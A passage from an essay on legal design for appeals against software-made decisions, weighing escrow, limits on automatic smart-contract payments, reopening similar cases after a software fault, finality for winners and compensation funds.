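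Escrow reduces the builder's risk. The homeowner pays the money to a neutral third party, which releases it when the appeal ends. But a homeowner who has to deposit $8,000 before appealing may have to give up a good case. Holding only the disputed part would be fairer. If she accepts that she owes $5,000 and contests $3,000 because of the loose tiles, she can pay the builder $5,000 at once and put the rest in escrow. A court could waive the deposit for people who can't afford it, but the builder would then bear the risk of not being paid.

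A third protection is to forbid software from making contested payments by itself. Arnone and Giacalone propose something close to this for disputes over digital currencies. In their design, smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that move money when certain conditions are met) would hold funds in escrow and carry out outcomes the parties had agreed on. The limit matters because many blockchain transactions are irreversible, so a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover.

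The rule would have prevented much of the damage in Michigan only if silence had not counted as consent. A court should therefore treat a payment as uncontested only if it has good evidence that the notice reached the person. Checking this for ten minutes in each of 10,000 cases would take clerks about 1,700 hours. Some debtors will also contest everything to gain time, making creditors wait for money that is plainly theirs. Charging interest during the delay would reduce this incentive, except for debtors who never expect to pay.

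### Deciding again, once or 400 times

Fresh review corrects more kinds of error than any other form of appeal, because the new judge can reconsider evidence such as photographs as well as the law. But it takes a lot of time for each error it corrects. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, 50 of them have good cases, and 40 of those win. At two hours per appeal, the judges spend 2,000 hours, or 50 hours for each mistake they correct. In the 950 cases where the first decision was right, the winner has to defend it again, perhaps losing another day's work.

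Reopening all similar cases automatically takes much less work per corrected error if the court can identify the fault. Suppose a homeowner wins her appeal because the software skipped handwritten pages, and the court finds from the log that it skipped them in 400 other files, half of which were wrongly decided as a result. Rereading all 400 takes 800 hours and corrects 200 decisions, or four hours per correction. Reopening the cases also helps people who never appealed. Australia could have done this in 2017, when Carney's first ruling identified a fault that affected everyone whose income the software had averaged.

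A programmer can usually list every case that a fixed rule affected. A language model may overlook a handwritten page in one file and read one correctly in the next, so the court would have to rerun the files or have people read them to find the errors. Without a record of what the software retrieved in each case, the court would not know which files to check first.

The main objection to reopening cases is the winner's interest in finality. A builder who received $8,000 two years ago may have spent it on suppliers and taxes. He did nothing wrong, and he can't run a business if he might have to return any payment because of a software error he could not have known about. An unlimited right to reopen cases would also make settlements less attractive, since neither side could be sure the dispute was over.

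A court or arbitration provider could protect both sides by compensating the homeowner itself and letting the builder keep his money, unless he had misled the software. Compensating 200 homeowners who each lost $3,000 would cost $600,000. Spread over 10,000 cases, that is $60 per case, which a provider charging $2,500 could afford. It would still need a time limit on claims, perhaps three years, so that it could set aside a predictable amount.

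Compensation works less well when the decision took away something other than money. If software wrongly orders an eviction and another family has moved in, a successful appeal can't give the tenant her home back without evicting that family. In those cases the court should delay enforcement until the appeal ends, even though a landlord with a good claim may lose several months' rent.
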